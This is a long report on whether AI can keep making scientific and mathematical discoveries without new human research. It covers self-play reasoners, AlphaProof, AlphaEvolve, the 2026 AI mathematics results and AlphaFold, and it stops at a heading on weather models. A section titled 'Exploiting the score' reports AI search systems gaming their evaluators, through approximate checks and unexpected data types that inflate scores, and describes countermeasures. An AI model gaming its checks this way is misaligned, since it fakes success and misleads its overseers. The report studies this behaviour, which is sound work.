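*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) brought self-play to language models. In its system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, one model invents short programming puzzles as the proposer and tries to answer them as the solver. Python runs the programs to find the right answers, so people don't need to write the puzzles or the solutions.

The puzzles come in three types. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, the solver might have to work out that an input of 3 gives 7, or find an input that gives 7. Or it might see only pairs of inputs and outputs, such as 1 and 3 or 2 and 5, and have to write the program.

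The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer earns nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails over several attempts at a puzzle. Otherwise it earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a puzzle solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. This pushes the proposer towards puzzles that are hard but possible. The only example people gave the system was a program that returns its input unchanged, and the model could have started without it.

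The "zero" in the name refers only to training after pretraining. The main models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, already pretrained on large amounts of text and code. Zhao and colleagues compared one of them with models from the same family that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning on human-collected problems.

| Model | Human-made problems used after pretraining | Coding tests (%) | Mathematics tests (%) | Average (%) |
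|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, the starting model | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero training | none | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The self-taught model had the best average, but its lead was less than two points. It improved a great deal in mathematics after practising only on code, though models trained on human mathematics problems were still better at mathematics. The models also started from different versions of Qwen2.5, and some of the mathematics tests have only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points to the score. With Meta's Llama 3.1 as the starting model, self-made puzzles raised the average by 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for human-made problems.

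A model's pretraining data seems to affect how much it can improve through self-play. Before self-play, the coding version of Qwen2.5 scored 3.6 points lower in mathematics than the general version. Afterwards it scored 0.7 points higher. The tests contain only problems that people know how to solve, so they measure skill at solving known problems rather than discovery. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a pretrained model can keep improving its reasoning without new problems from humans.

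### One round of AlphaProof's training

AlphaProof generated many proofs itself and learned from a proof checker, but its training also relied on a large amount of human work. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*) first pretrained its 3-billion-parameter network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then trained it on about 300,000 individual steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib.

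AlphaProof also needed problems to train on, because mathematics has no single starting position like the empty board in Go. The team took about a million problems written in ordinary language and had a version of Google's Gemini model translate them into Lean. Experts had translated about 2,500 problems by hand to prepare the model. It produced about 80 million translations, several for each problem. Many were wrong, and on 50 problems typical of the International Mathematical Olympiad, its first translation was right 60% of the time. But a mistranslated problem can still be useful for training, because it is a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

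The main training then repeats this cycle:

1. A scheduling program picks a statement, randomly asks for a proof or a disproof, and sets a limit on the search.
2. The network reads Lean's list of current assumptions and goals. It suggests tactics, which are commands that carry out a step of a proof, and estimates how many steps remain.
3. Lean tries each tactic and either rejects it or returns the new list of goals. A search program, adapted from AlphaZero's, explores the most promising branches further.
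4. The attempt ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or disproof, or when the search reaches its limit.
5. The training algorithm makes the successful tactics more likely and the estimates of remaining steps more accurate. It ignores failed attempts.
6. The scheduling program gives more computing to statements that AlphaProof has failed on, up to a limit. It gives priority to new statements and to those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time.

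For example, to prove that some prime number is larger than n, a tactic could define p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Lean would then list what remains to be proved, including that p is larger than n. This is true because every number from 2 to n divides n! exactly, so dividing n! + 1 by any of them leaves a remainder of 1.

In each batch of AlphaProof's training examples, 10% come from human proofs in Mathlib and 90% from its own proofs and disproofs. Avestimehr and colleagues proved that, at least in their model, continuing to replay original data like this can stop a training loop from narrowing onto its own earlier results.

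AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 processor-days, and translating the training problems took another 100,000. At the 2024 Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. It needed two to three days for each. Experts had translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and when a problem asked for an answer, the Gemini model had to guess it before the proof could begin.

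For the hardest problems, AlphaProof can generate its own training material. A Gemini model produces hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, some simpler and some more general, and AlphaProof trains again on them. This raised the share of past Olympiad problems it solved from 44% to 58%, but took about a thousand times as much computing per problem. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, it solved only 20% even with this method.

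Another Google system, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, has since surpassed these results, reaching gold-medal level in 2025 (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*). Hubert and colleagues identify a limit that matters more for research. Olympiad problems use a fixed set of mathematical concepts, while research also has to extend that set, which they call "theory building". They consider it an open question how to give AI a sense of which mathematics is interesting.

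### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) improves programs without changing the parameters of the language models it uses. A user supplies a description of the problem, a first program (which can be very crude), and an evaluation function that scores any proposed solution. AlphaEvolve then picks an earlier program from its database, shows it to a language model along with other good ones, and asks for a change to the code. It runs, scores and stores the changed program. High-scoring programs are more likely to be the basis for later changes, so the programs improve over many rounds.

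Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Its most widely known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49.

When Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, they mostly asked it for programs that search for a solution rather than write one down directly. A call to a language model is slow, but a search program the model writes can test millions of possibilities in 100 seconds. On an easy problem, a cheap language model beat the best published result for a few dollars. Occasional suggestions from a weaker model sometimes helped a stronger one, apparently by adding variety.

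Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem. A single fact also helped in one experiment, where AlphaEvolve had to find the smallest possible Nikodym set in a grid of q × q points. In such a set, every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly q log q points. When the team told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, it immediately began finding much smaller sets and eventually left out about that many points. For q = 10,201, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about a million.

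The hint contained no method, only the fact that a better answer existed, which people working on an open problem usually don't know. AlphaEvolve could evidently find the better sets but had stopped searching in the right direction. If human research stopped, nobody could give this kind of hint for a result that people hadn't already reached. The system might still find the answer without a hint, given more attempts or a better model, but the experiment didn't test that.

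Published ideas can help too. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research (2025)* describes an AlphaEvolve-style system that also searches the research literature, and this system outperformed evolution alone. The paper found that good ideas can be the bottleneck in broader scientific problems. In Prime Intellect's few trials, however, agents were slightly more creative without access to papers.

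Several AI systems together took one result from discovery to a checked proof. AlphaEvolve found a new construction for Kakeya sets (sets of points containing a line in every direction) in a three-dimensional finite grid. Gemini Deep Think derived a formula for its size and proved it, and AlphaProof translated that proof into Lean. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves, which AlphaProof couldn't handle, so the mathematicians checked it themselves. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* gives two acceptable options for AI-made mathematics, a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies the result.

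Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding results that current mathematics could already reach but that would have taken people too long. They don't recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight.

### Exploiting the score

Systems that learn or search without human judgement exploit flaws in their scores. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited a cheap language model that was doing part of the scoring, and at other times an approximate check, such as one that looked for negative values of a function at only certain points. For example, −sin²(10πx) is negative everywhere except at multiples of 0.1, where it is zero, so a check at those points would never find a negative value.

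Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, found similar behaviour while studying how people use AlphaEvolve. Some programs returned an unexpected type of data that caused the evaluation function to give an undeservedly high score. In other runs, scores rose gradually by chance, without real progress.

A longer search is more likely to find such flaws. If one program in 10,000 exploits a flaw, a run of 20,000 programs has an 86% chance of finding it. AlphaEvolve can generate tens of thousands of programs in a few days. A program that exploits the flaw gets a high score, which makes it a likely basis for new programs, so the rest of the search may mostly produce programs that do the same.

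Better checks reduce the problem. AlphaProof's internal tools include shortcuts that temporarily mark a goal as finished, so the final check runs the whole proof through Lean's standard program and confirms that it uses only Lean's three accepted axioms. The Absolute Zero Reasoner rejects programs that call certain sensitive packages, and runs each program twice to confirm that the answer doesn't change. Bäuerle and colleagues added a short test run and an AI critic that looks for known tricks before a compute-intensive search begins.

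People still do much of the remaining work. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians for three months, during which people with access to AlphaEvolve ran more than 2,300 experiments. The mathematicians often discovered what they wanted only after the system had found a way to satisfy their first description. They then changed the evaluation function and started again. AlphaEvolve can't modify that function, so it couldn't have made these corrections itself. Asking people to judge each answer wouldn't solve the problem either, because models can also exploit reward systems trained to imitate such judgements, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

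### Which fields have a good verifier

All these systems depend on a verifier that is fast enough to check millions of attempts and reliable enough that the search can't succeed by exploiting its errors. It also helps if the verifier can distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes got better results by replacing a count of successes with a score that rose gradually as a solution improved.

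| Field | Check | Time for one check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | The rules determine the winner | A minute or two for a fast game | Nothing |
| Formal mathematics | Lean checks the proof | Seconds | Whether the statement is the intended one and worth proving |
| Mathematical constructions and algorithms | A program scores the solution | Seconds to many hours | Whether the score covers every requirement |
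| New materials, by calculation | A quantum-mechanical calculation | Hours | Whether the calculation predicts how the material will behave |
| New materials, by experiment | Making and measuring the material | Up to months | What the measurement means |

A laboratory that tested one new material every hour, day and night, would need about 560 years to run as many trials as AlphaGo Zero played games in three days. Another obstacle is that AlphaEvolve relies on automatic scoring, so Novikov and colleagues leave tasks that require manual experiments out of its scope.

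Simulations are a possible way around this, and Bisht and colleagues recommend using them as verifiers when training AI for science. However, a simulation contains only the physics that people put into it, so it can show what a known theory implies but not that the theory is wrong. A search can also exploit a simulation's inaccuracies, as AlphaEvolve exploited its evaluation functions.

Computers can also design experiments long before anyone can carry them out. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* describes how the physicist Mario Krenn and fellow doctoral students spent months trying to design an experiment to observe a particular quantum state. Krenn's program Melvin found a design overnight, but getting the experiment to work took four more years.

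### Automated laboratories

Automated laboratories try to close this gap by running physical experiments in which software uses each result to choose the next one. Unlike a simulation, a physical measurement can contradict the theory that the software started with.

Since each trial is slow, choosing the right ones matters more than it does in Go. If a recipe has five ingredients and each can take ten different amounts, there are 100,000 possible recipes, and testing them all at one an hour would take more than 11 years. Bäuerle and colleagues note that automated laboratories routinely use methods such as Bayesian optimisation to keep the number of physical trials low. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to estimate how well each untested recipe will do and how uncertain that estimate is. It then picks a recipe that is likely to do well or whose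 result would be informative.

This can replace people in choosing the next experiment, but the search covers only the ingredients and amounts it was given, so it will miss the best recipe if that recipe needs a sixth ingredient. Somebody also has to decide what to measure. Bisht and colleagues discuss the search for solid materials to carry ions inside batteries. A good one has to conduct ions well, remain stable against the other parts of the battery and be practical to manufacture, and no single, easily calculated quantity covers all of this. An AI system can propose materials with whatever property it is asked for, but battery scientists still decide which property is limiting progress.

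Unexpected results are even harder for these systems to handle. Bisht and colleagues cite Ding and Li (2025), who found that language models in simulated research could extend known results step by step but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. If a battery material conducted far better than expected, for example, the right response might be to question the assumed explanation of how ions move through it, but Bisht and colleagues say that current systems discard such a measurement as noise. Theirs is a position paper, and newer models may do better, but the weakness matters here because an automated laboratory's main advantage over a simulation is that it can produce a result nobody predicted.

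Bisht and colleagues find that people specified the problem, provided the data and defined success in every example of AI-driven discovery they review, including some that used no laboratory. Some human work, such as building a laboratory or setting a goal, could remain useful after people stopped doing research. An automated laboratory could keep making new measurements towards an old goal, but without people it would need some other way to detect that the goal was wrong.

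## What the mathematical results of 2026 were built on

AI should get further without new human results in mathematics than in most sciences, because mathematics requires few measurements and software can check proofs. Its mathematical successes in 2026 didn't test whether AI needs people, because mathematicians kept publishing all year and developers kept training models on what they wrote. But we can examine what each result took from the existing record, what people contributed during the work, and what was new.

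### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems Paul Erdős posed. Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, and according to Quanta Magazine, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. In December 2025 Google DeepMind gave the 700 problems still marked open to Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia's own checking step passed 212 of its answers to Erdős's questions. Mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of these, and found 137 wrong and 63 technically correct. Of the 63, 50 answered a version of the question that Erdős can't have meant, often a trivial one, and the other 13 answered the question as he meant it.

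Eight of the 13 already had published solutions. Aletheia had found five of these in the literature. It solved the other three itself, and the mathematicians later found the earlier solutions. One was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed not to know that they had answered Erdős's question. Another problem was close to one from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. There was no sign of copying in Aletheia's logs, but it may have learned the answers during pretraining, a risk that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

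The other five appeared to be new, though three solved only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues judged that none would make a research paper on its own and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them. One follows immediately from published theorems. The count of new solutions fell from nine as the team and outside experts searched the literature, which took longer than checking the mathematics.

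Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that an earlier model, GPT-5, similarly found published solutions to ten Erdős problems that Bloom's site did not list as solved. So the existing literature contains answers that nobody had matched to the questions. If human research stopped, an AI could keep finding such answers until none were left.

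During the Aletheia project, people contributed mainly by judging what the problems meant. In one case the agent correctly solved a problem exactly as Erdős had printed it. A proof checker would have accepted the solution, but experts then realised that Erdős's wording was flawed.

### The unit distance problem

OpenAI's counterexample of May 2026 was a much bigger result. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with the right spacing gives many such pairs. With a spacing of 1/5, a typical point has 12 others at distance 1. Four lie along its row and column, and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Spacings that allow more of these combinations give more pairs, and with the best spacing, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n.

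Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that the number of pairs is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. Refuting this requires arrangements with at least n^(1+c) pairs for some fixed c above zero and arbitrarily large n.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) traces the model's construction to algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the ordinary fractions. The construction also uses an argument named after Golod and Shafarevich, who worked in the 1960s. Both were already in the mathematical literature. Nine mathematicians then verified and explained the proof.

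The new part was applying these ideas to this problem. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), an essay by the security researcher Bruce Schneier and a co-author, suggests that people missed this because the grid is so elegant that most mathematicians expected the conjecture to be true and tried to prove it. It adds that a number theorist who set out to refute the conjecture would probably have succeeded, but number theorists had no particular reason to work on it. However, Liu reports that many mathematicians consider the method novel enough for a top journal.

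Days later, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. If two companies' models could both do this, the published mathematics was probably sufficient for a disproof.

### Results from the summer

Liu's chronology includes several more results from July and August. In each, people posed the question and AI supplied much or all of the answer, but what people did in between varied.

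| Result | Open question | People's part in the work | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture, July | Is every polynomial map reversible if its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero? | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked with Claude Fable 5; others checked the answer by computer within a day | A map in three dimensions that sends different points to the same place |
| Hadamard matrices, August | Do these grids of 1s and −1s exist in 12 sizes below 2,000 for which nobody had found one? | Alpöge and two co-authors worked with Claude | Examples in all 12 sizes |
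| Ten results from OpenAI's Astra, August | Ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science | People prepared the manuscripts with the model | Proofs with Lean certificates, including the existence of a "non-sofic" group |
| Six-dimensional sphere, August | Does it have a complex structure, as Heinz Hopf asked in 1947? | Alpöge directed an internal version of Claude; others explained and formalised the proof | A 108-page construction |

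The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The counterexample is easy to check once found. Experts care most about the two-dimensional case of the conjecture, which was still open when Liu wrote in November.

Finding the ten Astra proofs took about $2,000 of model use, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Liu adds that researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas came from their own unpublished work. If so, Astra was using new human results.

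### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's 722 October papers cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it gave its model. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42%. Only 78 of the results, or 21%, were counterexamples. The full solutions amount to about 6% of the problems posed.

People contributed little during the search. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so the sources of the ideas in the others are hard to trace.

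One of the strongest results concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues say the proof contains a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers survive when certain multiples are removed. But the model's paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Even if the ingredients were familiar, the result seems to have surprised experts. The number theorist Frank Calegari commented that no one had imagined proving such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

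Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' first responses, including Roman Sauer's. A favourite trick of his is to replace a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with a related object from ergodic theory. He used it recently in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended that work in another paper. The trick and both papers appear in the model's solutions to two problems that Sauer says could hardly be more different. He was "stunned" and called the solutions deeply creative.

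Sauer's example supports both sides of the argument. The model took a single human idea further than its inventor expected, so the existing record probably contains many ideas that people haven't fully used. But the idea was fairly recent, and if people had stopped doing research before Sauer and Braun wrote their paper, the model would have needed another way to solve both problems.

The problems also came from people. Henry Wilton, another mathematician in the collection, calls open problems a resource the community developed over decades or even centuries. Nicholas Williams points out that mathematicians also have to decide which conjectures are good. Leech and colleagues note that the October release covers 90 of the 500 problems that an AI-compiled list ranks as the most important in mathematics. Models can pose new questions when such lists run out, but it would be harder to tell whether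 the answers matter.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in finite time. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid. The official problem statement allows such a force. Liu considers the version with a force less interesting and writes that mathematicians expected it to be much easier than the version without one.

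Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Alpöge for almost a year, with extensive help from Claude and from OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and the two had a breakthrough on August 15. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes both sides. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached the company. Buckmaster had put all the project's drafts into Codex and asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on them, but says he got no answer.

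OpenAI says it started agents on all the open Millennium problems because its internal model had improved greatly and because it heard rumours on September 1 that two Millennium problems had been solved. The agents had a proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that the company denies any ties to other research. According to Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, OpenAI says that it never saw the unpublished work and that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

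The public evidence doesn't show whether Buckmaster's drafts influenced the model. If they did, this would be a clear case of AI-driven discovery using new human results, although AI had helped write the drafts. Otherwise, two teams reached similar approaches from much the same published record.

Both accounts agree that news of progress elsewhere came before OpenAI's attempt. That news may have mattered even if it contained no mathematics. Georgiev and colleagues got much better results from AlphaEvolve just by telling it that a better answer existed. In August a writer at Understanding AI reported Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had already tried the Millennium problems without success. The rumours gave OpenAI a reason to try again with far more computing, but the model had also improved, so it's impossible to say how much each contributed.

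On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of blowup with no outside force, along with about 600,000 lines of Lean. AI did much of the work, but the project also drew on their long effort on the problem.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the announcement as four pages on Alpöge's personal website, with the Lean code. The method also proves the corresponding hypothesis for a wider family of functions.

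Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog, reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." By Alpöge's account, then, a professional mathematician helped choose the approach, and the model did much of the work near the end. In the October release, by contrast, most of the agents worked from a single prompt.

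It is hard to be more exact about who contributed which ideas, because a Lean file records every step of a proof but not who thought of it, or which of 17 million lines contain the important ideas. A 76,000-line version came out five days later, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The shorter version should make the ideas easier to find.

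Epoch AI has had the same difficulty with its list of open problems, which counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas came unambiguously from AI. It left out one solved problem because an author said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. The Riemann proof may also fail that test.

### Does AI only recombine known techniques?

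In an August essay, Schneier and a co-author sorted AI's mathematical successes into two kinds: counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and applications of known techniques to problems where experts hadn't thought of using them. They argued that AI had not yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework, but predicted that this might change fairly soon.

Most of the results are no longer counterexamples. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. Their share in OpenAI's release was similar, at 21%. If AI were mainly good at searching for odd examples, the share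 would be much higher.

The claim about known techniques has held up better. The unit distance construction, the October zeta function result and the two solutions that use Sauer's trick all rely heavily on older methods. Kevin Barreto, one of Feng's co-authors, helped get solutions to four Erdős problems from GPT-5.2 Pro, and he stresses that these closely follow earlier human arguments.

But human mathematicians recombine techniques too, and Sauer repeats the common saying that they have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* places solutions on a spectrum from reproducing a known answer to combining known results in ways that amount to real research, and says it can be hard to judge where a solution belongs. At a fine enough level of detail, every proof in Lean is a combination of axioms and earlier theorems. If "recombination" covers all of that, no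 proof could count against the claim.

A stricter test is whether an AI has introduced a concept that others then find useful. The mathematician Bessis argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that real innovation often lies in definitions. Bessis became known for proving a classical conjecture about certain groups of symmetries, but thinks the definitions that made the proof possible are much better work. Those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book.

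Mathematicians' accounts of the AI results don't settle whether AI can produce concepts that reorganise a subject. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits the October papers with "clever new ideas" that people could use for many new purposes once they understand them. Liu's notes also describe a framework that Pharos, an agent Liu helped to develop, created to unify two problems. Yet Liu describes a school of mathematicians who accept that AI is improving but still find it weak at building theories. A new idea can also help prove a result without reorganising a subject. The new sieve may turn out to be a concept that does so, but the paper is only two months old, and mathematicians usually need longer than that to learn which definitions are worth keeping.

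Judgements like these also go out of date quickly. In Epoch AI's early 2026 interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt suggested Olympiad gold as a good baseline for the hardest problems AI could solve, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out later that year.

### AI results that use earlier AI results

If human research stopped, AI systems would have to build on each other's work, and the October release contains an early example. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for a method that decides whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists. OpenAI's model proved the same for solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues report that the 62-page proof depends on two other new results in the same release. Four other papers in the release cite the result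 about the zeta function, and a later paper outside the release builds on it.

One piece of AI research can already depend on the output of another, at least over one or two steps. Longer chains would also pass on errors. If each of three papers has a 95% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.95³, or about 86%. For a chain of twenty, it is about 36%. Lean removes most of this risk if every link is a correctly stated theorem with a formal proof, but fewer than half of the October results had complete Lean certificates at release.

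AI can do some of the checking that Lean doesn't cover. Liu reports that OSVerify, an agent in which one model flags possible errors and another checks them, found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. But people have so far been involved in most of the work of turning AI results into something others can build on. They explained the unit distance proof, analysed the structure of the new Hadamard matrices and rewrote Aletheia's solutions for publication.

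### Why a run of successes can't settle the question

The pace of results in 2026 does not show whether AI will run out of usable ideas, because a large finite supply would at first produce results about as fast as an endless one. Suppose that the existing record makes 1,000 problems solvable, and that each unit of effort solves one problem at the start and proportionally fewer as fewer problems remain. After 50 units, AI would have solved about 49 problems, compared with 50 from an endless supply, a difference too small to detect reliably. After 1,000 units, the totals would be about 632 and 1,000.

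Models improved throughout 2026 and developers spent more on computing, so the number of results could rise even as the easier problems ran out. The Aletheia project found some evidence that they were running out. Within two months, other people had independently arrived at five of its 13 answers, which suggests that everyone was choosing from a small set of accessible problems. Stronger models then solved much harder ones. A few months of new papers add little to the mathematical literature, so most of the growth in results probably came from better models and more computing rather than new human ideas.

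The 2026 results are good evidence that a great deal could still be derived from the existing record. They don't show how much remains, because the unsolved problems are hard to interpret. OpenAI's model did not produce publishable work on about 3,600 of the problems it tried in October. Some of these may need only a longer run or a better model, and others may need a definition that nobody has thought of. Liu warns that in research, unlike in competitions, a technique that solved one problem often doesn't transfer to others, so success on one set of problems is a poor guide to the next.

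A more informative experiment would train successive models on the same old papers, give them the same list of unsolved problems, and let them use only those papers and each other's results. If the models kept solving problems as computing increased, that would suggest that the human record could support discovery for a long time. If they stalled, then started again after receiving some recent human papers, that would be the clearest sign so far that models need new ideas from people. No laboratory appears to have tried this, and it would be expensive because pretraining a leading model costs far more than running one.

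## Scientific models and the measurements they depend on

AI has made a lot of progress in mathematics by working from existing human writing. In biology, weather forecasting and materials science, models learn largely from measurements, and some also need new measurements every time they run. If human research stopped, the effect on these models would depend on who or what adds to each dataset and how long the data stay useful.

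### What AlphaFold learned from

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. To find the shape by experiment, researchers usually grow crystals of the protein and scatter X-rays off them, or freeze many copies and photograph them with an electron microscope. Since 1971 laboratories have deposited the results in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that opened with seven structures. It held about 170,000 when DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2 in 2020. The archive's American managers have estimated that determining a structure costs about $100,000 on average, so replacing that collection would cost around $17 billion.

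AlphaFold 2 also learned from protein sequences, the lists of amino acids in each chain, which are far cheaper to obtain than measured structures. Its software searches sequence databases for relatives of a new protein in other organisms and lines them up. If two positions far apart in the chain touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one often comes with a compensating mutation at the other. The aligned sequences therefore hold clues about the protein's shape, even if nobody has measured the structure of any of the proteins. The network used examples from the PDB to learn how to turn those clues into positions of atoms.

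AlphaFold also trained on its own predictions. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, used a first version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences and kept the high-confidence ones. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of its examples from these predictions and a quarter from the PDB, which improved accuracy.

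The team did only one round of self-training, kept the measured structures in the training data, and started each prediction from a real sequence, so this isn't the kind that leads to model collapse. The predictions couldn't contain more information about protein shapes than the data behind them, but they let the network train on hundreds of thousands of real proteins that had no measured structure.

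AlphaFold is weaker where measurements are scarce. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that having more than about 100 helps only a little. RNA structures are scarce, and RNA on its own makes up only about 1% of the PDB. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts RNA structures, but on those from a 2022 prediction contest it did worse than the best entry, which had help from human experts.

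The same pattern holds for drug-like molecules. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025), Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and similar models on 2,600 measured structures of proteins with small molecules attached, all released after the models' training data ended. The models were much less accurate when the pairing of protein and molecule was unlike any in that data.

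However, more structures of familiar kinds may add little. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) built OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2, and retrained it on much smaller selections of the PDB. Its predictions held up surprisingly well even when they removed almost all examples of one common structural element, such as the helix, from the training data. They kept the sequence alignments, though, so we can learn little from the experiment about proteins without relatives. The results do suggest that a halt in measurement would harm predictions of ordinary protein folding less than predictions of drug binding or RNA structure.

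### Did AlphaFold replace experiments?

The available evidence suggests that AlphaFold's predictions have not made experiments unnecessary or cut off the supply of new structures. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies science policy, found in *AI in Science* (2025) that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures than non-users. Laboratories that adopt new tools early may already have been more productive, and the comparison can only partly correct for that. But the PDB has continued to add well over 10,000 structures a year since AlphaFold's release, so there is no sign that experimental work has collapsed.

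Predictions make experiments easier. An X-ray experiment records the strength of the scattered rays but not their phase (how far through its cycle each wave is), and a crystallographer needs both to reconstruct the molecule. A good predicted structure provides a first guess at the phases. Before AlphaFold, researchers without a similar known structure often had to prepare extra crystals containing heavy atoms.

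Predictions also need checking. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024) compared AlphaFold's predictions with crystallographic data. Many matched very closely, but some with very high confidence scores were distorted or had parts in the wrong orientation. In the paper's title, they call the predictions "valuable hypotheses".

AI-designed proteins also have to be tested in a laboratory. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude models had tried to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, for 15 targets and succeeded on 14. Between 22% and 35% of the designs worked. At the lower rate, ten designs give a 92% chance of at least one that binds, assuming each succeeds or fails independently, but someone still has to make and test all ten. Two outside laboratories made and tested Claude's designs, according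 to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

### Weather models

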